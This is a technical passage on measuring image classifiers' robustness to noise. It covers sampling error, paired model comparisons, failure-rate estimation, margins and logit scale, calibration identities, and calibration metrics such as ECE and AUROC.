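To save computing, they replaced the m draws with a single draw, scaled to the average length of a noise vector. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 intensities, so the length of an ordinary Gaussian draw is already within a percent or two of that average. The scaling therefore changes almost nothing, and the shortcut measures average agreement rather than the all-or-nothing score.

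### How large the sampling error is

A test set is a sample from all the pictures that the tester might have used. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary from one such sample to another, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side covers the long-run average about 95% of the time. For accuracy A on n independent images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

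At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.0 percentage points with 590 images and ±0.4 points with 50,000. In a small test, a two-point difference between neighbouring noise levels can easily be due to chance.

Mean true-class probability needs the more general formula, which uses the spread of the individual scores s_i around their average s̄:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

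Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out both formulas for tests of language models, and they apply equally to pictures. Miller notes that using the yes-or-no formula for fractional scores tends to give intervals that are too wide. The reason takes one line. A score s between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so if its mean is μ,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

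The right-hand side is the variance of a yes-or-no score with the same mean, and the two sides are equal only if every s is 0 or 1. If true-class probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4, and the interval for 590 images shrinks from ±4.0 points to ±2.3.

Mean true-class probability can still be less precise than accuracy at some noise levels, because the two usually have different means. Under mild noise, for example, accuracy might be 98%, giving a per-image standard deviation of 0.14. True-class probabilities averaging 0.80 could easily have a standard deviation of 0.20.

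### More images or more draws

Part of the sampling error comes from the choice of images and part from the noise. Write μ_i for the average score of image i over all possible draws, v_i for the variance of its score between draws, and D for the number of draws per image. In Miller's decomposition, the variance of the overall score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[v_i]}{D}\right)$$

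More draws reduce only the second term, while more images reduce both. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/(6D) for D draws per item. Going from one draw to four halves the variance, and no number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 590 images, four draws each would narrow the interval from ±4.0 points to about ±2.9. Using the same computing time on 2,360 images with one draw each would narrow it to ±2.0. One draw per image is enough when estimating an average over a dataset if more labelled images are available.

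The tester should average the draws for each image first, then apply the general formula to those averages, because repeated draws of one image do not add new images to the sample. With 590 images and 100 draws each, treating all 59,000 results as independent gives an interval of ±0.4 points. In Miller's example, the correct figure is about ±2.3.

The same caution applies to frames from one video or blood cells from one slide. To compute the standard error for such groups, the tester adds up each group's deviations from the overall mean, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's standard error was about three times as large with this method as when the grouping was ignored.

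Repeating the whole test with new seeds shows how much the noise alone changes the result. In the evenly spread case, the accuracy on 590 images would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. This understates the standard error because it leaves out the variation from the choice of images. Averaging over many seeds removes the variation from the noise but leaves a standard error of 1.2 points from the choice of images.

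The robustness measure of Levene and Harris deals with this variation between draws. For each noisy copy of the whole dataset, they calculate their squared-distance error E, known as the Brier score. With y_i for the label of image i and p_i(k) for the probability of class k, as before, it is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{\left(1 - p_i(y_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y_i} p_i(k)^2}{2}$$ The mildly noisy cat from the first table has an error of 0.09 and the heavily noisy one 0.73. The measure is then the smallest error level that the dataset stays within with probability at least 1 − α:

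$$\rho(\sigma, \alpha) = \min\{\theta : P(E \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha\}$$

With α = 0.05, the tester adds fresh noise to the whole dataset many times and takes the 95th percentile of the errors. This is more cautious than taking the average, but the difference is small for large datasets. If one image's error varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95th percentile is only about 0.01 above the average for 1,000 images and 0.0015 above it for 50,000. The measure treats the images as fixed, so it doesn't replace the standard error. Levene and Harris have tried it on 1,000 MNIST digits and some small tables of non-image data, but it is still untested on photographs.

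Their curves divide ρ by the error on clean data, which can make an accurate model look fragile. The digit network's error doubles at a σ of about 0.15, while the error of a network that predicts heart disease has not quite doubled at σ = 1. But the digit network's error on clean data is 0.014, compared with 0.106 for the heart-disease network, so even after doubling it is only about a quarter of the heart-disease network's clean error.

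### Comparing two models on the same noisy images

Suppose model A is right on 325 of 590 noisy images and model B is right on 295, a difference of 5.1 points. Both models classified the same images, and images that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by taking the difference in score on each image and applying the general formula to those differences. Treating the two scores as separate samples ignores the pairing and gives an interval of ±5.7 points for the difference, so by that calculation the difference could be due to chance.

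If both models are right on 254 images, A alone is right on 71 and B alone on 41. Images that both models get right or both get wrong contribute a difference of zero. The paired interval is ±3.5 points, narrow enough to put A ahead. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it needs no extra runs.

A noise test can use the same random draws, as well as the same images, for both models. Some draws happen to hide an important edge and lower both models' scores, and sharing the draws lets that effect cancel in the difference. The simplest way to share them is to save the noisy images and give both models the same files. If the models take images of different sizes, adding noise after resizing gives them different draws even with the same seed. The comparison is then paired by image but not by noise, which is still better than an unpaired comparison.

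### The failure rate of a single image

An accuracy of 99% can mean that every image fails on 1% of draws, or that 1% of images fail on every draw. One draw per image gives the same average in both cases. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues report the share of images that stay correct on at least a given fraction of draws. For the standard ResNet-18 under noise of ±0.03, average accuracy was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of the images stayed correct on at least 99% of draws.

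With 100 draws per image, the 99% requirement is rough. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once and therefore passing. The share of images that pass is useful for comparing models, but a pass is a poor basis for declaring any one image safe.

If an image fails on a fraction f of draws, the standard error of the measured rate after m draws is √(f(1 − f)/m). Setting this equal to a fraction r of f gives

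$$m = \frac{1-f}{r^2 f}$$

For a failure rate f of 0.01 and r = 0.1, m is 9,900. For a failure rate of one in a million and the same r, m is about 100 million.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, consider direct counting infeasible for failures this rare and estimate the rate from a much smaller sample. RoMA makes about 1,000 noisy copies of an image and records, for each, the highest probability the model gives to any class other than its prediction for the clean image. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the extremes, to check whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value h with (h^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and tests again. If the values pass either time, RoMA calculates how many standard deviations a threshold, usually 0.6, lies above their mean, and uses the normal curve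 to estimate the failure rate. If they fail both times, it gives no result.

In the paper's first example, the highest wrong-class probability has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. RoMA counts a noisy copy as a failure only if a wrong class gets a probability above 0.6. This threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96%. The score is the chance of avoiding a confident error. The prediction still changed for about half of the noisy copies, because a wrong class with a probability above 0.5 must rank first.

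The normality assumption is riskiest when failures are rare, which is also when RoMA is most useful. In a second example, the threshold is 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 10,000 (the paper prints 99.98% robustness, which would be two in 10,000). A sample of 1,000 draws would usually contain no such failure, so the Anderson–Darling test can check only the main body of the distribution. A separate kind of error, such as one caused by a false edge in the noise, might occur in one draw in 2,000. There would be a 61% chance that 1,000 draws included no such error, and the fitted curve could then greatly underestimate the failure rate. Passing the test shows only that the sample contains no clear evidence against normality, although Levy and Katz say that the test guarantees the soundness of their scores.

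Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave normally distributed values without the transformation. With it, RoMA completed 82% of its runs in an experiment across many noise strengths and 90.48% at a single strength. The images without a result may well differ from the rest, so an average over the completed runs could be too high or too low.

Direct counting is also more practical than the paper suggests, at least for small networks. The single-strength experiment used 1,000 draws for each of 10,000 images and took 37 minutes. At that speed, it would take about six hours to measure 1% failure rates on all 10,000 images to within a tenth of their value, or to measure a one-in-a-million rate on one image with the same relative precision. A tester who needs RoMA for rarer failures can first compare its estimates with direct counts on a few images.

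## Why accuracy and true-class probability fall at different rates

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. The model is right whenever the margin is positive, whether it is 0.1 or 10. True-class probability also depends on the size of the margin. In the first table, mild noise cut the cat's margin from 3.5 to 1, which lowered the probability without changing the answer.

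Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the true class's term makes the dependence visible. For an image of class y,

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-g_k}}, \qquad g_k = z_y - z_k$$

Here g_k is the true class's lead over class k, and the margin m is the smallest of these leads. One rival is exactly m behind and the other K − 2 are at least m behind, so

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_y \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

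The upper limit is the logistic function of the margin m. With two classes the probability equals this limit, and with more classes the range of possible probabilities widens. A margin of 1 puts the probability between 0.58 and 0.73 with three classes, but between 0.003 and 0.73 with ImageNet's 1,000, because the 999 other classes can together have nearly all of the probability even when each scores slightly lower than the true class.

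### The limits that accuracy sets

A right answer has a true-class probability of at least 1/K, and a wrong answer has one of at most 1/2. These are the two limits from Corbière and colleagues, turned round. If accuracy is A, a share A of the images contributes between 1/K and 1 each to the mean true-class probability P, and the other images contribute between 0 and 1/2 each. Adding the contributions gives

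$$\frac{A}{K} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

At 50% accuracy on ImageNet, P could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.75. A P of 0.9 guarantees an accuracy of at least 80%, but a P of 0.5 sets no minimum. The upper limit on P doesn't depend on K, so the check that showed the malaria study's confidence figure was impossible works for any number of classes.

Recording the mean top-class confidence C as well narrows the possible range of the mean true-class probability P. The top-class and true-class probabilities differ only on images the classifier gets wrong, and by at most 1 on each. If A is the accuracy, P must therefore lie between C − (1 − A) and C. A value outside that range means there is a mistake in the code or the table.

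On CIFAR-10 images, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in the range from 1/K to 1/2. They suggested overconfidence as a possible reason, since a network that gives nearly all of its probability to one class rarely gives the true class a probability in that range. They also proposed dividing the true-class probability by the top-class probability. This ratio is 1 for every right answer and e^m for a wrong one, so it depends only on the margin m, not on the number of classes. For the heavily noisy cat image, whose margin is −2, the ratio is about 0.14.

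### How noise reaches the margin

The gradient of the margin, ∇m, lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel intensity. For small additive noise ε, the change in the margin is roughly a weighted sum of the changes in the pixels:

$$m(x + \varepsilon) \approx m(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\,\varepsilon_i$$

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this sum is normally distributed. Its mean is the clean margin m, and its standard deviation, the spread s, is σ times the length of the gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) used this approximation in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* to estimate the probability that noise leaves a prediction unchanged. With two classes, that probability is Φ(m/s) for a correctly classified image.

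Two images with the same clean probability can therefore react very differently to noise. Suppose both have a margin of 2, which is a probability of 0.88 with two classes, and the gradient has length 10 for one image and 40 for the other. At σ = 0.1, the spreads are 1 and 4, and the chances of a right answer are 98% and 69%. The clean softmax probability doesn't change with σ, and when Han and colleagues tested it as an estimate of the chance of keeping the prediction, it was the worst of the estimates they tried.

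With more than two classes, the classifier is correct only if the true class scores higher than every other class. If it has a 97.7% chance of outscoring each of two other classes, its chance of outscoring both is between 95.4% and 97.7%, depending on how often the two failures coincide. Han and colleagues modeled the true class's leads over all the other classes with a joint normal distribution, because they found that the leads were strongly correlated in practice. Their estimates for 50 CIFAR-10 images took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 20 minutes for 10,000 draws per image, but became less accurate as σ grew.

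The approximation also extends to other kinds of noise because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small pixel contributions is close to normal even if the individual changes are not. But replacement noise also changes a pixel of intensity x by q(½ − x) on average, because the pixel's new colour averages mid-grey. The mean margin can therefore drift in proportion to q, even in a linear network. Clipping has a similar effect on dark and bright areas.

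In a real network the mean margin moves for another reason as well. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. If a unit's input has mean u and standard deviation t under noise, its average output is

$$u\,\Phi(u/t) + t\,\varphi(u/t)$$

A unit with a clean input of −1 outputs 0 on the clean image, but its average output is 0.08 with t = 1 and 0.40 with t = 2. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derived the exact mean logits for a network with one layer of such units in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, and Alfadly and colleagues later used this compact form. The average is higher than the clean output for every unit in the layer, so noise lowers the mean margin only if the extra activity favours the rival classes on balance, which depends on the trained weights.

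The formula isn't exact for deeper networks, so Bibi and colleagues replaced the layers before and after one set of units with linear approximations. They tested this on LeNet, a small digit-recognition network. For most digits, the mean logits from the formula were within 10% of those from 75,000 noisy draws, but for the digits 4 and 5 the ratios were 0.58 and 0.70. The variances typically differed by a factor of about two. The mean is easier to predict than the variance, but neither prediction is reliable enough to replace sampling.

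There is a firmer limit on the spread. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, used the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which applies to nonlinear functions too. For the margin it gives

$$s^2 \le \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla m(x+\varepsilon) \rVert^2\right]$$

The average is over the noisy copies, so a network's spread can still be large if its gradient is small on the clean image but large on the noisy copies.

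The best evidence that margins are close to normal comes from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021). They drew 1,000 noisy versions of each of 100 images and ran them through 50 small residual networks that differed only in training seed. At σ = 0.25, a normal distribution centred on the clean logits fitted very well. At σ = 1.0, it fitted noticeably worse because the mean had moved, but a normal distribution centred on the average of the noisy logits still fitted well.

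Those networks were trained on noisy images, which tends to make a network closer to linear around each image. An ordinary network may well depart from the approximation at a much lower σ. A tester using the normal model should therefore estimate the mean and spread from the margins of noisy draws, not from the clean margin and its gradient. Each draw's margin is ln(p_y / max_{k≠y} p_k), which can be calculated from the saved probabilities, but saving the logits avoids rounding problems when a probability is very close to 0 or 1.

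### A model with two classes

Take one image in a two-class problem and let its margin under noise be normal with mean μ and spread s. Then

$$A = \Phi(\mu/s), \qquad P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}\;\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m-\mu}{s}\right)dm$$

A is the probability that the margin is positive, and P is the average of the logistic function over the margin's distribution. The table gives values computed by numerical integration. The last column shows the result when all logits are multiplied by four.

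| Mean margin μ | Spread s | Accuracy A | True-class probability P | P with logits × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

True-class probability starts to fall before accuracy does. On a clean image with a margin of 4, accuracy is 1 and true-class probability is 0.98. If noise lowers the mean margin to 3 and gives it a spread of 1, accuracy is still 0.999, but true-class probability has dropped to 0.93. As the mean margin falls further, accuracy drops faster, and the two are equal when the mean margin is 0. Below that, true-class probability is higher than accuracy.

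A result in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) explains this pattern. If an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution is added to each logit, the chance that a class then ranks first is exactly its softmax probability. P is therefore the accuracy the model would have if this noise were added to its logits as well as the pixel noise to its input. With two classes, the logit noise changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.8. This noise is present even for a clean image, so P starts below 1. It also moves the chance of a correct prediction towards one half, from above or below.

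The integral for P has no simple exact form, but if the probability were a normal curve Φ(m) instead of the logistic function, its average would be exactly Φ(μ/√(1+s²)). Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, give both this identity and the standard approximation for the logistic function:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu/\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}}$$

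*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that the π/8 comes from stretching the normal curve until its slope matches that of the logistic function at m = 0. The formula is within 0.005 of the numerical values in all four rows. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) starts by matching variances instead of slopes, which replaces π/8 with 3/π². That version gives 0.79 for the second row, where the numerical value is 0.775, so matching slopes works better there. Neither version covers the softmax with three or more classes, where a tester has to average over draws.

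Mucsányi and colleagues also give an approximation for the mean square of the logistic function, which can be used to calculate how much the probability varies between draws. For μ = 2 and s = 2, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a score of 1 or 0. For an image like this one, estimating P therefore takes about half as many draws as estimating A to the same precision.

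The spread s affects both A and P even when the mean margin stays the same. Horváth and colleagues showed that averaging the logits of several networks trained from different seeds reduces the spread without changing the expected margin. In the second row, halving s to 1 would raise A from 0.84 to 0.98 and P from 0.78 to 0.84. In the fourth row, it would lower A from 0.31 to 0.16, because fewer noise draws would give a positive margin.

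In the two-class model, spread alone cannot push accuracy on a correctly classified image below 50%. With μ fixed at 4, A falls to 0.84 at s = 4 and approaches 0.5 as s grows. If an image that the model classified correctly without noise fails on most noisy draws, its typical margin has changed sign, which suggests nonlinearity in the network, clipping or the drift from replacement noise. This reasoning is weaker with more classes, because different wrong classes can score highest on different draws.

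A test set mixes images at different points on these curves. If half the images are like those in the first row and half are like those in the fourth, A is 0.65 and P is 0.66 over the whole set. These averages nearly agree even though A and P differ for both kinds of image, so a small gap at one noise level is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

### The effect of logit scale

Multiplying every logit by four also multiplies every margin by four, so no margin changes sign and accuracy stays the same. In the two-class model, μ and s both grow by a factor of four, so μ/s is unchanged. The second dose of noise stays at about 1.8, which is now small compared with the margins, so P moves to within 0.01 of A in every row of the table.

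Scaling the logits can change a published curve substantially. In the cat example, the true-class probability at the three noise levels is 0.95, 0.67 and 0.11 with the original logits, and 1.00, 0.98 and 0.0003 with logits four times as large. The drop under mild noise shrinks from 0.28 to 0.02, although the network classifies every image the same way.

Delattre and colleagues describe the general case with a temperature t, which divides the logits before the softmax. As t approaches 0, the top class's probability approaches 1 and P approaches A. As t grows, every probability approaches 1/K. By choosing t, a developer can place the P curve almost anywhere between these extremes without changing how well the model recognises noisy pictures.

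An early fall in P is therefore poor evidence that one model is less robust than another, because the model may only have smaller logits. One remedy is to choose a temperature for each model so that its top-class confidence matches its accuracy on clean held-out images, and to keep that temperature fixed for the whole sweep. Guo and colleagues proposed this kind of temperature scaling to improve calibration. It removes the differences in scale that exist before any noise is added, and any differences that remain are at least partly an effect of the noise. Choosing a new temperature at each noise level would hide the effect the test is supposed to measure.

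Swingler also recorded the rank of the correct label, another useful measure alongside P because it depends only on the order of the logits. Averaged over 14 kinds of image degradation, InceptionV3 was the most robust of Swingler's three networks by rank, accuracy and P. Logit scale cannot affect accuracy or rank, so it doesn't explain InceptionV3's lead on those two measures.

### A gap between A and P in a calibrated model

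Like the two-class model described earlier, a fully calibrated model usually has a gap between A and P. A model is fully calibrated if its probabilities for all the classes match the observed frequencies. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that assigns 0.7 to no tumour, 0.2 to a benign tumour and 0.1 to a malignant one. If the classifier is fully calibrated, then among 100 patients with these outputs, 70 would have no tumour, 20 would have a benign tumour and 10 would have a malignant one.

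Now suppose a model gives the outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for 100 images and is fully calibrated. It picks the first class every time and is right on 60 images. The true-class probability is 0.6 on those 60 and 0.2 on the other 40, so its mean is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

Accuracy is 60% and mean true-class probability is 44%, with no miscalibration. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, interpret the lower number as the accuracy of a model that draws its answer at random from its own probabilities instead of choosing the top class. A calibrated model is less accurate this way because random draws don't make full use of the information in its output.

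The general identity follows from splitting the average by class. Write Y for the true class of a random image. If class k is the true one on a fraction p_k of the images that receive probability p_k for it, then

$$P = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[p_k\,\mathbf{1}(Y=k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k^2\right]$$

where **1**(Y = k) is 1 when the true class is k and 0 otherwise. Under full calibration, accuracy is also equal to the mean top-class probability. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

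$$A - P = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k\,(p_{\max} - p_k)\right]$$

No term in the sum is negative, so P cannot exceed A for a fully calibrated model, apart from sampling error. The two are equal only when all the classes that receive any probability receive the same amount. The crossing in the table's last row is therefore proof of miscalibration, but the gap in the second row is not.

For a fully calibrated model, the gap also has a maximum. If the top class has probability a, the gap is largest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. It stays below a − a² however many classes there are, and a − a² is at most 0.25, when a is one half. With two classes, the maximum gap is 0.125, when a is 0.75. If P is more than 25 points below A on a large test set, or more than 12.5 points below with two classes, the model cannot be fully calibrated.

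Standard calibration checks test only the top class, and Kirsch and Gal point out that passing such a check does not guarantee that the identity holds. Suppose the outputs are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. The top class is perfectly calibrated, but the average of Σp² is 0.46, while the measured P is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.42. The shortfall comes entirely from the two lower classes.

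A tester can calculate Σp² without labels, but using it to estimate P for pictures from daily use assumes that the model is calibrated on those pictures. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved a closely related result, that the rate at which pairs of trained networks disagree equals their average test error if the networks are calibrated as a group. Kirsch and Gal showed that this theorem is essentially the identity above, and objected that using it is circular, because checking calibration on the new pictures requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. In their experiments, calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more. The objection also applies to a noise sweep, since calibration at σ = 0 does not guarantee calibration at σ = 0.38.

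The comparison is still useful when labels are available. If P is clearly lower than the average of Σp² at some noise level, the model gives the true classes less probability than its own outputs imply. Checking this needs no extra model runs if the full set of probabilities is already saved.

### The end of the curve

Under very strong noise, the picture no longer affects the output in any useful way. If the K classes are equally common, A and P both end at 1/K, and they do so whatever the output looks like. A model that gives every image the same probabilities p_1 to p_K has

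$$P = \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\,p_k = \frac{1}{K}$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. It also picks the same class every time, which is right for one image in K. With ten classes, a model that gives each class 0.1 and a model that gives "frog" a probability of 1 for every image both finish with A = P = 0.1.

A model that switches between classes at random from one draw to the next also averages 1/K on both measures, as long as its output is unrelated to the true class. Top-class confidence (C) distinguishes these cases, because it is 0.1 for the model that spreads its probability evenly across the classes and 1 for the model that puts all of it on one class. A chart of A and P should therefore include C as a third curve, to show whether the model ends up giving low-confidence predictions or confident wrong ones.

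Heavy noise may leave a classifier with low confidence in every class. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way on balanced classes, that guess is a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes. There may be exceptions, so confidence under noise has to be measured.

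The floor of 1/K is only a chance level, and A and P can both fall below it if the noise makes the model systematically mistake one class for another. They can also end well above it if the classes are unbalanced. In the drivers' eyes example, about 86% of the test images showed closed eyes. A model that gives "closed" a probability of 1 for every image has A = P = 0.86. If it instead gives "closed" 0.86 and "open" 0.14 for every image, accuracy is the same but P is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. Before interpreting the end of a curve, a tester should calculate what a model with the same output for every image would score on the test set.

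### The arithmetic mean and the mean log probability

Some tests average the logarithm of the true-class probability instead of the probability itself. With the sign reversed, this is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise during training. Taking the exponential of the mean log probability gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which puts it back on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i)\right) \le P$$

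G gives much more weight to confident errors than P does. If 99 images have a true-class probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of one in a million, P is 0.89 and G is 0.78. Lowering that one image's probability to one in a trillion barely changes P but lowers G to 0.68.

In the four rows of the two-class table, G is 0.97, 0.70, 0.34 and 0.19. It starts close to P but then falls much faster, and it is below accuracy in every row. The difference comes from the left side of the margin distribution, where margins are strongly negative. There the probability is already near 0 and can hardly fall further, but its logarithm keeps falling by about 1 for each point the margin drops.

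Noise can even move the two means in opposite directions. An image with a margin of −1 and no spread has a true-class probability of 0.27 on both measures. Adding a spread of 2 around the same mean margin raises P to 0.35, because the model now classifies some noisy copies correctly, but lowers G to 0.19. Extra spread around a fixed mean always lowers G because of Jensen's inequality, which Alfadly and colleagues used in designing a training method. The inequality implies that the average cross-entropy over noisy copies is never lower than the cross-entropy at the average logits.

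The two means also respond differently to logit scale. For the three versions of the cat, P is 0.58 and G is 0.41. Multiplying the logits by four raises P to 0.66, close to the accuracy of two out of three, but lowers G to 0.07, because the classifier now gives its one wrong answer an extremely high probability. If a developer inflated the logits to flatten the P curve, the drop in G would reveal it.

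The arithmetic mean is better for plotting beside accuracy, since both are averages between 0 and 1 and the limits on P apply. The log measure is better for detecting confident errors, but a few images can dominate it, so it needs a larger test set and a check on which images affect it most. A tester should also calculate it directly from the logits, because at ordinary computer precision a very small probability can round to 0, and a single logarithm of 0 makes the average minus infinity.

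## Checking whether the model's confidence falls with its accuracy

Images in everyday use come without labels, so systems often use a classifier's top-class confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. Under noise, this works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. To check this, a tester needs to measure, at each noise level, the gap between mean top-class confidence and accuracy, the expected calibration error, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

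### The gap and the expected calibration error

The gap is mean top-class confidence minus accuracy (C − A). A positive gap means the model is overconfident. Its standard error comes from applying the general formula to each image's confidence minus its score, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 590 images and confidences near 0.7, the 95% interval is about ±3.7 points, so a gap of three points could be chance.

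Mean confidence can equal accuracy even when the model is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, because the errors can cancel. Suppose that at one noise level the model gives 50 images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 40 of them right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.5 and gets 30 right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, but the model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.10 on the second.

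Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the images into bins by top-class confidence and compares accuracy with confidence inside each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

B_s is the set of images in bin s, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean top-class confidence of that set. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin.

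The bins have to group images by top-class confidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) defines them by the probability of the labelled class instead, which is probably a misprint. Taken literally, that definition would put all of a two-class model's right answers in different bins from its wrong ones. A model that always gives its top class 0.8 and is right 80% of the time would then have an ECE of 0.32 instead of 0.

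Small samples inflate ECE, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as error in every bin. If confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.10 with 100 images and 0.01 with 10,000. A useless model can also have a low ECE. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, its ECE is 0 and its accuracy is 10%.

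### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The third number, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't have this weakness. Ferdous describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, three right answers might have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. A confidence score that carries no information about correctness has an AUROC of 0.5.

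AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have a good AUROC while all its confidences are far too high. The tester should calculate it separately at each noise level. If clean and noisy images are pooled, AUROC can be high just because the model is less confident and makes more errors on noisier images, even if its confidence is no higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones among equally noisy images.

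### How confidence has behaved under noise

The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy come from a medical study, *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2022). Ahmed, Dera and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet18, on three sets of 28 × 28 images: slides of bowel tissue (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and organs in CT scans (OrganAMNIST). They then added Gaussian noise to the test images and compared mean softmax probability with accuracy.

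| Dataset | Classes | Gap at the lowest noise | Gap at the highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 9 | 13.4 points | 80.0 points |
| DermaMNIST | 7 | 17.2 points | 87.6 points |
| OrganAMNIST | 11 | 6.2 points | 78.5 points |

Mean confidence and accuracy both lie between 0 and 100%, so these gaps limit the values each can take. For the skin lesions at the highest noise, mean confidence was at least 87.6% and accuracy was at most 12.4%, which is worse than picking one of the seven classes at random.

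The noise was moderate, at least for the tissue slides of PathMNIST. The paper reports its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. If that is the usual ratio of powers, σ is the picture's root-mean-square intensity times 10^(−SNR/20). The highest noise there was 13.42 decibels, which makes the factor 0.21, so a picture with a root-mean-square intensity of 0.7 would get a σ of about 0.15, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. The lowest noise was practically invisible, so the gaps in the third column are the overconfidence that these networks had on clean images. Nobody had recalibrated them, and part of the gap under noise may be this same overconfidence.

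*KS(conf)* found a milder pattern in five ImageNet networks. Its comparison of noisy and clean confidence scores uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. For a batch of m images and a false-alarm rate α, the test raises an alarm when the statistic is above roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}{m}}$$

With 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.051, so the share of images below some confidence value has to change by about five percentage points for the test to detect a difference. Gaussian noise of σ = 5 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale) was undetectable for two of the networks, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge, even with large batches.

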